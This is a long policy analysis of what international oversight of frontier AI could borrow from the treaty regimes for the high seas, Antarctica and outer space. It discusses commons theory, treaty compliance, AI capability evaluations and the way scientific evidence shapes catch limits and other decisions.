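# What international oversight of frontier AI can take from the regimes for the high seas, Antarctica and outer space

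## Three regimes beyond national borders, and frontier AI oversight today

The high seas, Antarctica and outer space are the three large areas where no state holds generally recognised sovereignty. States govern each through a combination of treaties, standing commissions and settled practice, usually called a "commons regime". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that developers build on them. No treaty deals specifically with frontier AI. Governments that want international oversight of it have reason to study the commons regimes, under which rival states agreed to share data, open their sites to one another and limit their own activities. Some of those arrangements have lasted more than sixty years, and governments can also learn from the ones that failed. Transferring a mechanism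 from one of these regimes means using its working parts in another field, adapted to the new conditions.

### The oceans

A coastal state controls a belt of territorial sea and, out to 200 nautical miles, an exclusive economic zone in which it decides who may fish or drill. The high seas, which lie beyond, cover nearly two-thirds of the ocean and roughly half of the Earth's surface, according to LSE's *What was the need for the BBNJ Agreement*. After 1945 coastal states claimed ever wider stretches of water, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982 and in force since 1994, settled how far those claims could reach. The United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* show 172 parties as of February 2026. The United States is not among them, but it treats parts of the convention as customary law, which binds states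 even without a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026).

The convention leaves most of the daily work to specialised bodies. For fishing, it obliges states whose nationals exploit the same stocks to negotiate conservation measures (United Nations, 2015). They do so mainly through regional fisheries management organisations. Each organisation covers one stretch of ocean or one group of species, such as tuna, and its members set catch limits and rules on gear. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 added detail for stocks that move between national waters and the high seas. It has 95 parties, including the United States, which has not joined the convention.

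The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, writes the standards for ship safety and pollution but has no inspectors at sea. The flag state, which registers a ship, has primary authority over it and is first in line to enforce the standards. Port states can also inspect foreign ships that call at their ports or refuse them entry. The International Seabed Authority regulates the minerals of the deep seabed. It has been fully operational since 1996 but, as of January 2026, did not yet permit full commercial mining.

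Under this division of labour, each body looked after its own industry, and none was responsible for protecting marine life across all of them. States spent nearly two decades negotiating a remedy, the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement, or High Seas Treaty). They adopted it on 19 June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026. The United Nations lists its four main subjects: marine genetic resources and the sharing of benefits from them, protected areas and similar tools, environmental impact assessments, and help for poorer states with skills and technology. The hundredth party joined in September 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026), and Nigeria deposited its ratification two months later (allAfrica, *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN*, 2026).

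So far the agreement tells us more about how states make a treaty than about how well one works. Its governing body, the Conference of the Parties, first meets in January 2027, and LSE notes that basic matters remain open, including who will manage the protected areas. The older bodies also keep their powers. Regional fisheries organisations will keep setting quotas, according to Climate Adaptation Platform's *High Seas Treaty Unlocks Global Ocean Conservation Progress*, which draws on the World Resources Institute.

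### Antarctica

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap, and the dispute led to armed confrontations. Argentine forces fired warning shots at a British party at Hope Bay in 1952, and a year later British marines captured two Argentine sailors on Deception Island. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

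Scientific cooperation offered a way around the territorial dispute. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, twelve countries ran more than fifty stations in Antarctica. According to BELSPO, the Belgian science policy office, they wanted a mechanism to keep that cooperation going. The same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, and it took effect on 23 June 1961. It applies south of 60° South, reserves the area for peaceful purposes, bans nuclear explosions and guarantees freedom of research. It also freezes the territorial dispute. Claimants give up nothing and other states need not recognise their claims, but nothing done while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.

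Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 58 parties to the treaty, 29 of which are Consultative Parties with decision rights. Twelve hold that status as original signatories. The other 17 earned it by doing substantial research in Antarctica and persuading the existing Consultative Parties to admit them. Decisions at the yearly Consultative Meeting require consensus, meaning that no Consultative Party formally objects, so any one of them can block a decision.

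The parties have added further instruments as new problems came up, and the whole set is commonly called the Antarctic Treaty System. In the 1970s, trawlers were catching large quantities of krill, the small crustacean on which much Southern Ocean wildlife feeds. In response, a 1980 convention created CCAMLR, the commission that regulates fishing and conservation in the Southern Ocean. CCAMLR has to consider how a fishery affects the predators that depend on the catch, as well as the stock itself. In 1988, states negotiated a convention to regulate mining, but it never entered into force. The Madrid Protocol of 1991, in force since 1998, instead bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It also set up a Committee for Environmental Protection, which advises the Consultative Meeting.

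### Outer space

The space regime grew out of arms control. The superpowers feared nuclear weapons in orbit and a race to claim the Moon. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the 1963 test-ban treaty eased Soviet concerns enough for broader talks, and both superpowers submitted drafts in 1966. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' summary, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. NTI's status page, *Outer Space Treaty*, last updated in April 2026, lists 116 ratifications.

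The United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* bars parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or stationing them anywhere else in space. The ban does not cover conventional weapons in orbit, but parties may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes. The treaty also makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space.

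Four more treaties followed, covering the rescue of astronauts (1968), liability for damage (1972), the registration of space objects (1975) and activities on the Moon (1979). UNOOSA tracks ratifications of all five. The Moon Agreement is the weak one. Hegglin, a fellow at the Human Security Centre, points out that it is the only one that none of the United States, Russia and China has ratified.

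The main forum is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which dates from 1958 and has grown to 110 member states. It has one subcommittee for scientific and technical questions and another for legal ones (Martinez, 2026, *COPUOS at a turning point*). It makes every decision by consensus, and its decisions are not binding. In the Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom*, Ely Sandler, a research fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, calls space "essentially not governed" at the international level, because states never defined the Outer Space Treaty's key terms or built detailed rules on them. That description fits satellite traffic and debris well, but it fits the ban on territorial claims less well. No government has claimed any part of the Moon, although several equatorial states asserted rights over the geostationary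 orbit above them in 1976.

### Freedom of use, non-appropriation and common heritage

Three legal ideas run through these treaties, and they are easy to confuse because all of them travel under the label "global commons".

Freedom of use means every state may enter and use the area without asking permission. On the high seas, the Law of the Sea Convention lists freedom of navigation, overflight, cable-laying, construction of artificial islands, fishing and research, all subject to "due regard" for the interests of other states. The Outer Space Treaty opens space to all states in similar terms. Freedom of use does not include a rule for dividing resources fairly. A vessel that lawfully catches a tuna on the high seas owns the tuna, so fishing needed a second set of rules.

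Non-appropriation means that no state can make the area its own. The convention invalidates any claim of sovereignty over the high seas. The Outer Space Treaty bars appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", so a state that built a permanent base on the Moon would gain no title to the ground beneath it. Sandler regards the treaty as unclear on whether a company may own the ice or metal it extracts there. Antarctica has no equivalent rule, but the freeze on claims has much the same practical result while leaving seven governments free to maintain that part of the continent is theirs.

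Common heritage is the most demanding of the three. The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, the part of the convention on the deep seabed, gives all rights in the minerals to "mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the Seabed Authority acts. Nobody may acquire the minerals except under the Authority's rules. The Authority must also share the financial benefits equitably and promote the transfer of mining technology to developing states.

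Industrialised countries objected to these terms, and several, including the United States, refused to sign the convention in 1982. An agreement in 1994 removed many of the provisions they objected to, and the convention then entered into force, but the US Senate has never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up US permits for seabed mining in areas beyond national jurisdiction, outside the international system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Authority replied that the mandate to regulate such mining "rests solely" with it. The dispute is the first hard test of common heritage, a long-standing principle that has never been used to divide real income because nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially under the Authority's rules.

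### Frontier AI oversight in late 2026

Unlike the high seas, Antarctica or outer space, a frontier model usually belongs to a company that trained it in data centres on some state's territory, so calling AI a commons is a political proposal rather than a description of the law. Existing oversight has developed within companies and states, and it relies on a few technical terms.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Lawmakers usually measure training compute as a total number of arithmetic operations, which a developer can estimate before training begins. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, at which a model triggers extra duties like testing or restricted release. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but a fixed compute figure goes out of date as developers learn to get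 more ability from the same number of operations. Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the danger, but they depend on tests that can miss what a model can do. Both kinds of rule work less well for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download the model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

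Company policies came first. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. In a typical policy, the company sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and commits to stronger security and safeguards when a model crosses one. It can also change the thresholds. Government testing institutes provide a partial outside check. The United Kingdom set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Japan, Singapore and others have their own institutes. They test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but largely by agreement with the developers.

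Binding rules exist at the national and regional level, but they differ. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. China requires providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator, while the US federal government has relied on export controls and voluntary testing. There is much less oversight internationally. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can bind a state or a company. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human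 rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no tests or limits for frontier models. No proposal for an international AI agency has been adopted.

### A test for transfer

Comparisons between AI and the commons are more useful when they take one mechanism at a time and examine what it does, what it needs in order to work, and whether those conditions exist for AI. Most analogies tend to go no further than noting that both cross borders and involve rivals, so a treaty that worked for one might work for the other.

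A catch limit in a fishery keeps the total take of a stock below a figure that scientists consider safe. It works only if scientists can estimate the stock, somebody can weigh the catches, and the vessels sharing the quota are known. If boats land half their catch unrecorded, the limit stops working because the second condition is not met. An international cap on training compute would have the same form. Its success would depend on whether outsiders could count the chips and operations as reliably as port officials weigh fish, and on whether compute remained a good indicator of what models can do.

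## How frontier AI differs from an ocean, a continent or an orbit

A catch limit protects a shared stock of fish. It is less obvious what shared thing a cap on training compute would protect, since companies own both the chips and the models. The parts of the commons regimes worth borrowing depend partly on whether AI is a commons at all.

### Whether AI is a commons

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if an owner can keep others from using it at a reasonable cost. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives an international example of each combination. An oil reserve is a private good because it is both rivalrous and excludable. A satellite network is a club good because it is excludable but can add a subscriber without reducing service for the others. Ocean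 fish stocks and Antarctic resources are common goods, or common-pool resources, because they are rivalrous and it is hard to keep others from using them. A stable climate is a public good because it is neither rivalrous nor excludable.

The parts of frontier AI are different kinds of economic goods. Chips are private goods because a chip that is training one model cannot train another at the same time, and its owner can keep others from using it. Model weights can be copied without loss, and using a model does not deplete it the way fishing depletes a tuna stock. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers decides who may use the model and at what price, which makes a closed model a club good. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer exclude anyone, including people who want to misuse the model, and the model becomes a public good in the economist's sense.

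The case for collective treatment is stronger for safety from catastrophe. If developers prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, everyone benefits, including states that contributed nothing, and protecting one country does not leave less protection for others. Companies pay the full cost of safety measures but capture only part of the benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues expect them to spend too little and to rely on one another's efforts. They also point out that safety research often overlaps with capabilities research. A technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, so a government may not want a rival to have it. However, a great power may have enough to lose that it pays for safety whatever other states do, and an international agreement would then add less.

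From the developer's side, the same risk is a negative externality, because the developer collects the revenue while strangers bear part of the possible harm. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, nevertheless describe a commons, which they define as society's capacity to benefit from AI without disaster. They compare it with the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. In both cases the gains are private and the losses are shared. But emissions add up, so every tonne avoided helps, and governments can divide a total into national shares. An AI catastrophe could come from one careless developer even if all the others behave well, so dividing up a total would do little to prevent it. A minimum standard for every capable developer would do more, and among the rules in the commons regimes it most resembles a ship-safety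 rule, more than a fishing quota.

Some scholars think private ownership matters less. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, treats a commons as a way of making decisions, in which the people who produce and depend on a resource govern it together. Examples include data cooperatives, publicly funded supercomputers, and BigScience, a research collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, but the labour of hosting, documenting and maintaining it can run out. These are real commons whose members chose to pool what they had. The owners of the most capable models have not chosen to do so, and Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that only a handful of firms and states have access to the computing clusters that frontier training requires. Governments that regulate frontier AI are therefore dealing mostly with private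 property that has public side effects.

### Ostrom's principles and what changes when the users are states

Research on the commons is still useful, because much of it is about how people cooperate when nobody can order them to. In a 1968 essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders on an open pasture will keep adding animals until they ruin it, because each herder gets the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage. Hardin saw two remedies, state control and private property.

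The political economist Elinor Ostrom and others collected cases of communities that had found a different way to manage shared resources. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes a satellite comparison of grassland in northern Asia. About three-quarters of the pasture had degraded on the Russian side and more than a third on the Chinese side. Both governments had imposed collectives, and China had later divided land among households. In Mongolia, where herders still moved their animals between shared seasonal pastures, a tenth had degraded. Three regions are weak evidence, but a larger study of irrigation in Nepal found a similar pattern. Land at the far end of a canal, where water runs short first, was in full use for the equivalent of 2.4 growing seasons in 97 farmer-owned systems, compared with 1.8 in 21 government-owned systems.

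From cases like these Ostrom derived eight design principles, published in 1990. Communities that kept a shared resource going for generations tended to have:

1. clear boundaries around the resource and around the group entitled to use it;
2. rules that fit local conditions and tie what users take to what they contribute;
3. a say for most users in changing the rules;
4. monitors who answer to the users or are users themselves;
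5. sanctions that start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence;
6. quick and cheap ways to settle disputes;
7. outside authorities that accept the users' right to organise themselves;
8. in larger systems, several nested layers of organisation.

*Local commons and global interdependence* (Keohane and Ostrom, 1995) points out that no higher authority enforces the agreements states make with one another. Villagers who share a resource and depend on distant officials may be just as unable to get their agreements enforced. An earlier paper, *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (McGinnis and Ostrom, 1992), argued that the underlying logic of a shared-resource problem is similar at the local and global scales.

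Shared resources are harder to govern at a global scale, though. Ostrom and colleagues list larger numbers of participants, wider cultural and economic differences, faster change, and having only one planet on which to experiment. Treaties also bind only the states that consent to them, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins, whereas a village council can bind a dissenting herder by majority vote.

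Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examines how the eight principles apply to global resources and to the risks of emerging technologies. He drops the principle of clear boundaries, which makes little sense for something like the climate, and keeps most of the others in altered form. Monitors, for example, have to be independent of the biggest users, who know the most about their own activities and gain by under-reporting them. He also adds principles that small communities rarely needed, such as investing in science and planning for the rules to change.

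Frontier AI is not an exact fit for his picture of a global commons, which has millions or billions of users. The companies that train the leading models are few enough to list, so drawing a boundary around them is feasible. His point about interests is harder to answer. In a fishing village, the people who overfish are among those who go hungry. With AI, a few developers can impose a risk on billions of people who have no part in their decisions, and they hold most of the evidence about their own models. Independent monitoring therefore matters more for AI than it did for most of the communities Ostrom studied.

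### Territory, visibility, value, speed and spread

Five conditions largely determine whether a mechanism from these regimes would work for frontier AI. The first is territory. Data centres stand on sovereign soil, and their owners are subject to national law. A government can close or inspect one without asking any other state, which no government can do to a foreign trawler on the high seas. Enforcement at home is therefore easier than in the commons, but access for outsiders is harder. A government that lets foreign inspectors into a data centre is opening its own territory, whereas the Antarctic Treaty froze the question of whose territory the stations stood on. Hausenloy and Dennis observed in 2023 that a small group of states could cover most advanced development, since a few firms, mostly American, dominated it. Such a group would now have to include China, whose developers produce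 the best open-weight models.

Frontier AI development is also harder to monitor than activity at sea, in Antarctica or in orbit. Patrol aircraft can spot a trawler, radar can follow a satellite, and a polar station is hard to hide. A large data centre is also conspicuous, and a frontier training run uses a noticeable amount of electricity. But the same chips can train a model for drug discovery or one for breaking into computer networks, and the two look alike from outside the building, so counting chips does not show what they are used for. Even developers know only part of what their models can do, because an evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists. Ostrom and colleagues contrast trees, which a forester can count, with migratory fish, which are much harder to assess. Frontier models are closer to the fish, with the added difficulty that their owners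 want to keep them secret.

The value of Antarctica and the Moon was largely a guess when states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Nobody was mining Antarctica, and nobody had landed on the Moon. Frontier AI already earns large sums. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. The military value of frontier AI is harder to estimate, but an intelligence service has obvious uses for a model that can break into a well-protected network. The high seas are the closest of the three commons to frontier AI in this respect, because fleets were already making a living there when states wrote the modern rules. Established industries also use their earnings to resist regulation. Stern cites parts of the US coal and oil industries,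 which helped to generate opposition to climate science to block limits on emissions.

Cybersecurity tests are a good measure of how fast frontier AI is advancing. The UK AI Security Institute runs "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

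The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore better evidence of how fast abilities are growing than of what would happen to a company with an alert security team. Even so, April to December is about as long as the Outer Space Treaty took to enter into force after opening for signature, which was quick for the three regimes. The BBNJ Agreement took nearly two decades to negotiate and another two and a half years to take effect. Ostrom and colleagues worried in 1999 that faster change makes it harder to learn by doing because old lessons stop applying, and for a regulator of frontier AI, a lesson can go out of date between one annual meeting and the next.

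Spread means how soon others catch up with the leader. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States followed within months, but France, the third country to launch its own satellite, did so only in 1965. China and Japan followed in 1970. In AI, the followers are months behind, and they often give their models away. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Using general benchmark scores, Sebastian Raschka estimated a shorter lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models by his calculation, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

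The two estimates measure different abilities, and Raschka's leaves out the stronger models that leading companies have not released, so the gap to the true frontier may be larger. If the gap in cybersecurity stayed at six or seven months, then by around the middle of 2027 anyone could download a model with the abilities that the UK institute reported in December. Under an agreement among the few states that host the leading developers, those states would have roughly six or seven months before the same abilities were available far outside the group.

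### The Outer Space Treaty as a model

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind who now runs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, has made the best-known case for learning from one of these regimes. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, points out that the superpowers agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in the middle of the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. They settled a short list of principles before they could foresee every use of space and left the details for later. Harding considers that modesty a strength. She sees the same mixture of scientific promise, uncertainty and superpower tension around AI, and concludes that agreement on general principles is possible for AI too.

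Harding acknowledges that the treaty's drafters missed some things, including space debris and the fall in the cost of reaching orbit. She also writes that the treaty does not account for private companies such as SpaceX. This slightly overstates the gap, because the treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do, although it has no detailed rules for commercial activity. In her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, she takes the comparison further, calling AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space was in the mid-twentieth century. She gives much of the credit for the treaty to Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson.

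Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, reviewed Harding's book alongside two other histories of technology in *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026). He agrees that the public should have more say over AI but finds space a curious example to rest the case on, since private interests now drive space exploration. He also thinks Harding's story depends heavily on exceptional leaders, which limits its use now that the United States shows little wish to lead. In a footnote to the working-paper version, Chesterman (2025) adds that neither space nor AI was ever truly a blank sheet. The point is even stronger for AI now that binding rules are in force in the European Union, China and California.

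His preferred precedents include the limits on weapons of mass destruction, but he is cautious about those too. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world, and bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide. He expects AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. That contrast holds well for a finished model, which fits on a few drives, but less well for training a new frontier model, which takes scarce chips and a lot of money. He also reviews the campaigns between the 1920s and the 1940s for international bodies to control military aviation and then atomic energy. Both failed, leaving more modest oversight of civil aviation and nuclear power.

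Chesterman argues that the main obstacle is that AI companies hold the power and do not want to limit their own profits, while the public, which has an interest in restraining them, has little leverage. In 1967, by contrast, the American and Soviet governments ran the space programmes they were agreeing to restrain. Chesterman also noted in January 2026 that diplomats of the 1950s had recent memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI offered no comparably visceral evidence of harm. The cyber-range results have since made the danger more concrete, but laboratory tests do not move voters as the destruction of a city does.

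Harding's argument best supports the claims that hostile governments can agree early on a short text and that such a text can be worth having. It gives much less support to the idea that the agreement would constrain anyone with a lot to lose.

### Whether the treaties held because little was at stake

Sceptics of all such comparisons argue that states complied with the commons treaties because the treaties required little of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, is the classic statement of the general argument. It measures the depth of an agreement by how far the agreement makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A shallow treaty requires little more than its members would do anyway, so nearly all of them comply.

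Suppose that a state can gain G by cheating on an agreement of depth *d*, and that it expects other states to respond with a punishment that costs it P. It has a reason to comply as long as

P ≥ G(*d*).

The gain from cheating is usually larger when an agreement demands more, so G rises with *d*. If P is low, as it is in most treaties, only undemanding agreements survive. Their compliance records look excellent, but they may have changed very little.

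Parts of the space regime fit this description. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) recalls that a Soviet space station, Salyut-3, test-fired a cannon in orbit in the 1970s. The treaty was already in force, but its weapons ban does not cover conventional weapons such as cannons. It does ban nuclear weapons in orbit, but these offered little that missiles on the ground could not already do. The two astronomers call the treaty a weak legal instrument that relies on goodwill, but also the best option so far. The deep seabed is the opposite case, and it also supports the sceptics. The terms there were demanding, and several industrialised states stayed out of the convention until the 1994 agreement softened them, while the United States has never joined.

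The Cold War record shows that rivals can make agreements, but refuting the charge that those agreements were shallow requires cases in which a government gave up something it cared about. The usual reply to that charge is that the stakes were high during the Cold War, and Harding makes a version of it when she says that the world of 1967 was at least as dangerous as today's. But hostility between states is separate from the value of what they are negotiating over, and two enemies can easily agree to leave alone something that neither of them wants.

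Antarctica provides better examples of states making concessions than space does. British and Argentine forces had confronted each other there in the decade before the Antarctic Treaty, and all seven claimants agreed that nothing they did under it would strengthen their claims. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspection of its Antarctic stations at a time when it was resisting extensive inspection at home. These concessions were real, but small compared with restraining an industry that earns $100 billion a year.

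States settled the status of Antarctica and the Moon before they knew what either was worth. Promises that are easy to make at that stage can become burdensome later. Governments can no longer act that early on today's chatbots and coding agents. For abilities that no company yet sells, such as AI that improves itself without human direction, they are still in roughly the position they were in when they agreed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. The speed of development suggests this will not last long.

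Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument also allows for a deep agreement that needs little punishment. If a government believes that a reckless training run could cause a disaster on its own territory, its gain from secretly permitting one stays low even when the agreement is demanding. This depends on how seriously governments take the danger. Hausenloy and Dennis reported in 2023 that AI researchers disagreed about the danger, and saw this as an obstacle to common safety goals.

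### The five conditions compared

| Condition | High seas | Antarctica | Outer space | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No sovereign; the flag state has primary authority over each ship | Seven territorial claims, frozen by treaty | No state may appropriate any part; each state answers for its own operators | Data centres and developers under national law |
| Visibility | Ships are visible; fish stocks and catches are harder to measure | Few stations, hard to hide | Launches and orbits are visible; a satellite's purpose is less so | Buildings and power use are visible; the purpose of a training run is not |
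| Value | Fishing was already profitable when states wrote the modern rules; no commercial seabed mining under the Seabed Authority's rules | No mining in 1959; a large krill fishery by the 1970s | Mostly government programmes in 1967; heavy private investment now | $100 billion in annualised revenue at two developers by July 2026 (Todd); immediate military uses |
| Speed | Nearly two decades to negotiate the BBNJ Agreement | Krill catches grew in the 1970s; a convention followed in 1980 | Ten years from Sputnik to the Outer Space Treaty | From the first win on a weakly defended test network to the hardest one between April and December 2026 (UK AI Security Institute) |
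| Spread | Any state can register ships | 12 states with decision rights in 1959, 29 now | Eight years from Sputnik to the third country with its own launcher | Open-weight models 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity (Epoch AI) and about 3 months behind on general benchmarks (Raschka) |

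## Shared science as the basis for decisions

Governments rarely accept a limit because a rival asks for one, but they are more likely to accept it when their own scientists helped make the measurements behind it. The commons regimes differ in who collects the data, who owns them, who assesses them, and how far the deciding body has to follow the scientific advice. Frontier AI is harder to observe than the commons, so data collection is the hardest part to copy.

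### The Geophysical Year and the Antarctic Treaty

During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from more than sixty countries measured the weather, the ice, the upper atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field at the same time and by agreed methods. National committees ran the stations and sent copies of their results to World Data Centres. The United States and the Soviet Union each hosted one centre, and several other countries shared a third, so neither superpower could cut off access by closing its own. An American meteorologist spent the winter of 1957 at Mirny, the Soviet station in Antarctica, while a Soviet colleague wintered at the American base Little America. Governments were less open about rockets and satellites, which had military uses.

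The Antarctic Treaty turned this practice into an obligation, as Leary and Jabour explain in *The resilience of scientific co-operation as a foundational principle*. Article III requires the parties to exchange research plans and scientists, and to exchange their observations and results and make them "freely available". The duty applies "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and each government decides how much that is. The article sets no deadline or penalty. The Outer Space Treaty attaches the same qualification to its duty to inform the public and scientists about activities in space.

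States also had practical reasons to share. Working in Antarctica is expensive, and national programmes save money by pooling ships and supplies. Research also earns a state its decision rights, which is why Leary and Jabour call science the "currency of credibility" there. A government that hid its results would struggle to show that it had done substantial research. AI developers mostly have the opposite incentive, because a research result is worth more while competitors do not have it.

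The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR) does most of the assessing. Scientists founded it in 1958, before the treaty existed. During the treaty negotiations Chile proposed an Antarctic research institute, but the other states did not take this up, and SCAR has remained non-governmental. Its full members are national scientific organisations from countries with active Antarctic programmes. SCAR submits papers to the yearly Consultative Meeting, including working papers, the type most likely to lead to binding rules. In 2019 it wrote or co-wrote five working papers. One contained a code of conduct for research on animals, which the meeting adopted as a non-binding resolution.

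The Consultative Parties are not obliged to act on SCAR's advice. Leary and Jabour say, for example, that scientists have supplied enough data to regulate biological prospecting, the search for useful compounds in Antarctic organisms, but that policymakers have failed to respond. They also reject a 2023 study's claim that SCAR has become a political actor serving powerful states, pointing out that scientific data often contradict what governments want. This only partly answers the claim, since an adviser can report the data honestly and still influence policy through its choice of topics.

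### How catch records become a catch limit

CCAMLR connects evidence to decisions much more tightly. Its usual sequence for a fishery is:

1. Vessels record what they catch, where, and with how much fishing effort. Observers on board measure and sample the catch, and research ships carry out separate surveys.
2. The flag state sends the records to CCAMLR's secretariat in Hobart, Australia. CCAMLR's scientists may use them, but anyone who wants to publish them needs the permission of the state that supplied them.
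3. Working groups of scientists from the member states estimate the size of the stock and calculate a safe catch, with a special method for krill.
4. The Scientific Committee, on which every member of the commission has a seat, turns the results into advice. If its members cannot agree, their report must set out all the views.
5. The commission adopts a catch limit by consensus.

The 1980 convention requires the commission to base its measures on "the best scientific evidence available" and to take "full account" of the committee's advice. The first phrase means that the commission should use the best evidence it has now, even if it is poor, rather than wait for better. The second does not oblige the commission to follow the scientists' recommendations. Neither phrase settles who decides which evidence is best when the scientists disagree, which matters because the committee's members represent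 their governments.

Under the BBNJ Agreement, by contrast, members of the Scientific and Technical Body will serve as experts, not as national delegates. Parties will nominate them and the Conference of the Parties will elect them, but the conference has yet to decide how to select members and how long they will serve. When a state proposes a protected area, the body first reviews the proposal. The secretariat then consults governments, scientists and existing organisations, the proposing state revises its text, and the body makes a recommendation that the conference must take into account when it decides. The body will also help to develop standards for environmental impact assessment. It will depend on data from others, because the agreement gives it no research fleet and no power to demand catch records from the fisheries organisations.

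Space agencies hold much of the evidence on orbital debris and also write much of the advice. Several of them formed the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993. Its 2002 guidelines recommended, among other things, that operators remove satellites from crowded low orbits within 25 years of the end of their missions. The UN's space committee, COPUOS, drew on this work for its own guidelines in 2007. The agencies knew the engineering and their governments accepted the text, but both sets of guidelines are voluntary.

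### Scientific doubt as a reason to wait

The International Whaling Commission shows how long a dispute over evidence can postpone a decision. Its founding convention of 1946 requires catch rules to be based on scientific findings but also to take the interests of the whaling industry into account. In the 1950s most of the commission's scientific advisers warned that fin whales in the Southern Ocean were declining. Dutch scientists replied that the data did not prove it, and the Dutch government, which had a whaling fleet to protect, resisted cuts. The commission kept the Antarctic quota near 15,000 "blue whale units" (one blue whale or two fin whales each) for most of the decade. In 1960 it turned to outside experts in population statistics, who confirmed the decline and advised far deeper cuts. The commission did not cut the quota to 4,500 units until 1965.

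CCAMLR had a similar dispute in 2021, when Russia refused to agree to a catch limit for toothfish around South Georgia, a British-administered island that Argentina claims. Russia disputed the stock assessment and argued that the fishery took too many immature fish. Other members objected that Russia was rejecting the best available science. Although Russia's argument sounded cautious, its refusal left the fishery without an agreed limit, and the United Kingdom issued fishing licences on its own authority the following year. Members have also asked for more research when blocking marine protected areas.

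Governments may not follow scientists' advice even when the scientists agree. In 2008 the scientists who advise the Atlantic tuna commission recommended a catch limit of 15,000 tonnes or less for eastern bluefin tuna, and the commission set it at 22,000. It cut the limit to 13,500 a year later, when Monaco was proposing a ban on international trade in the fish. The threat of losing the export market probably did more to bring about the cut than another stock assessment would have.

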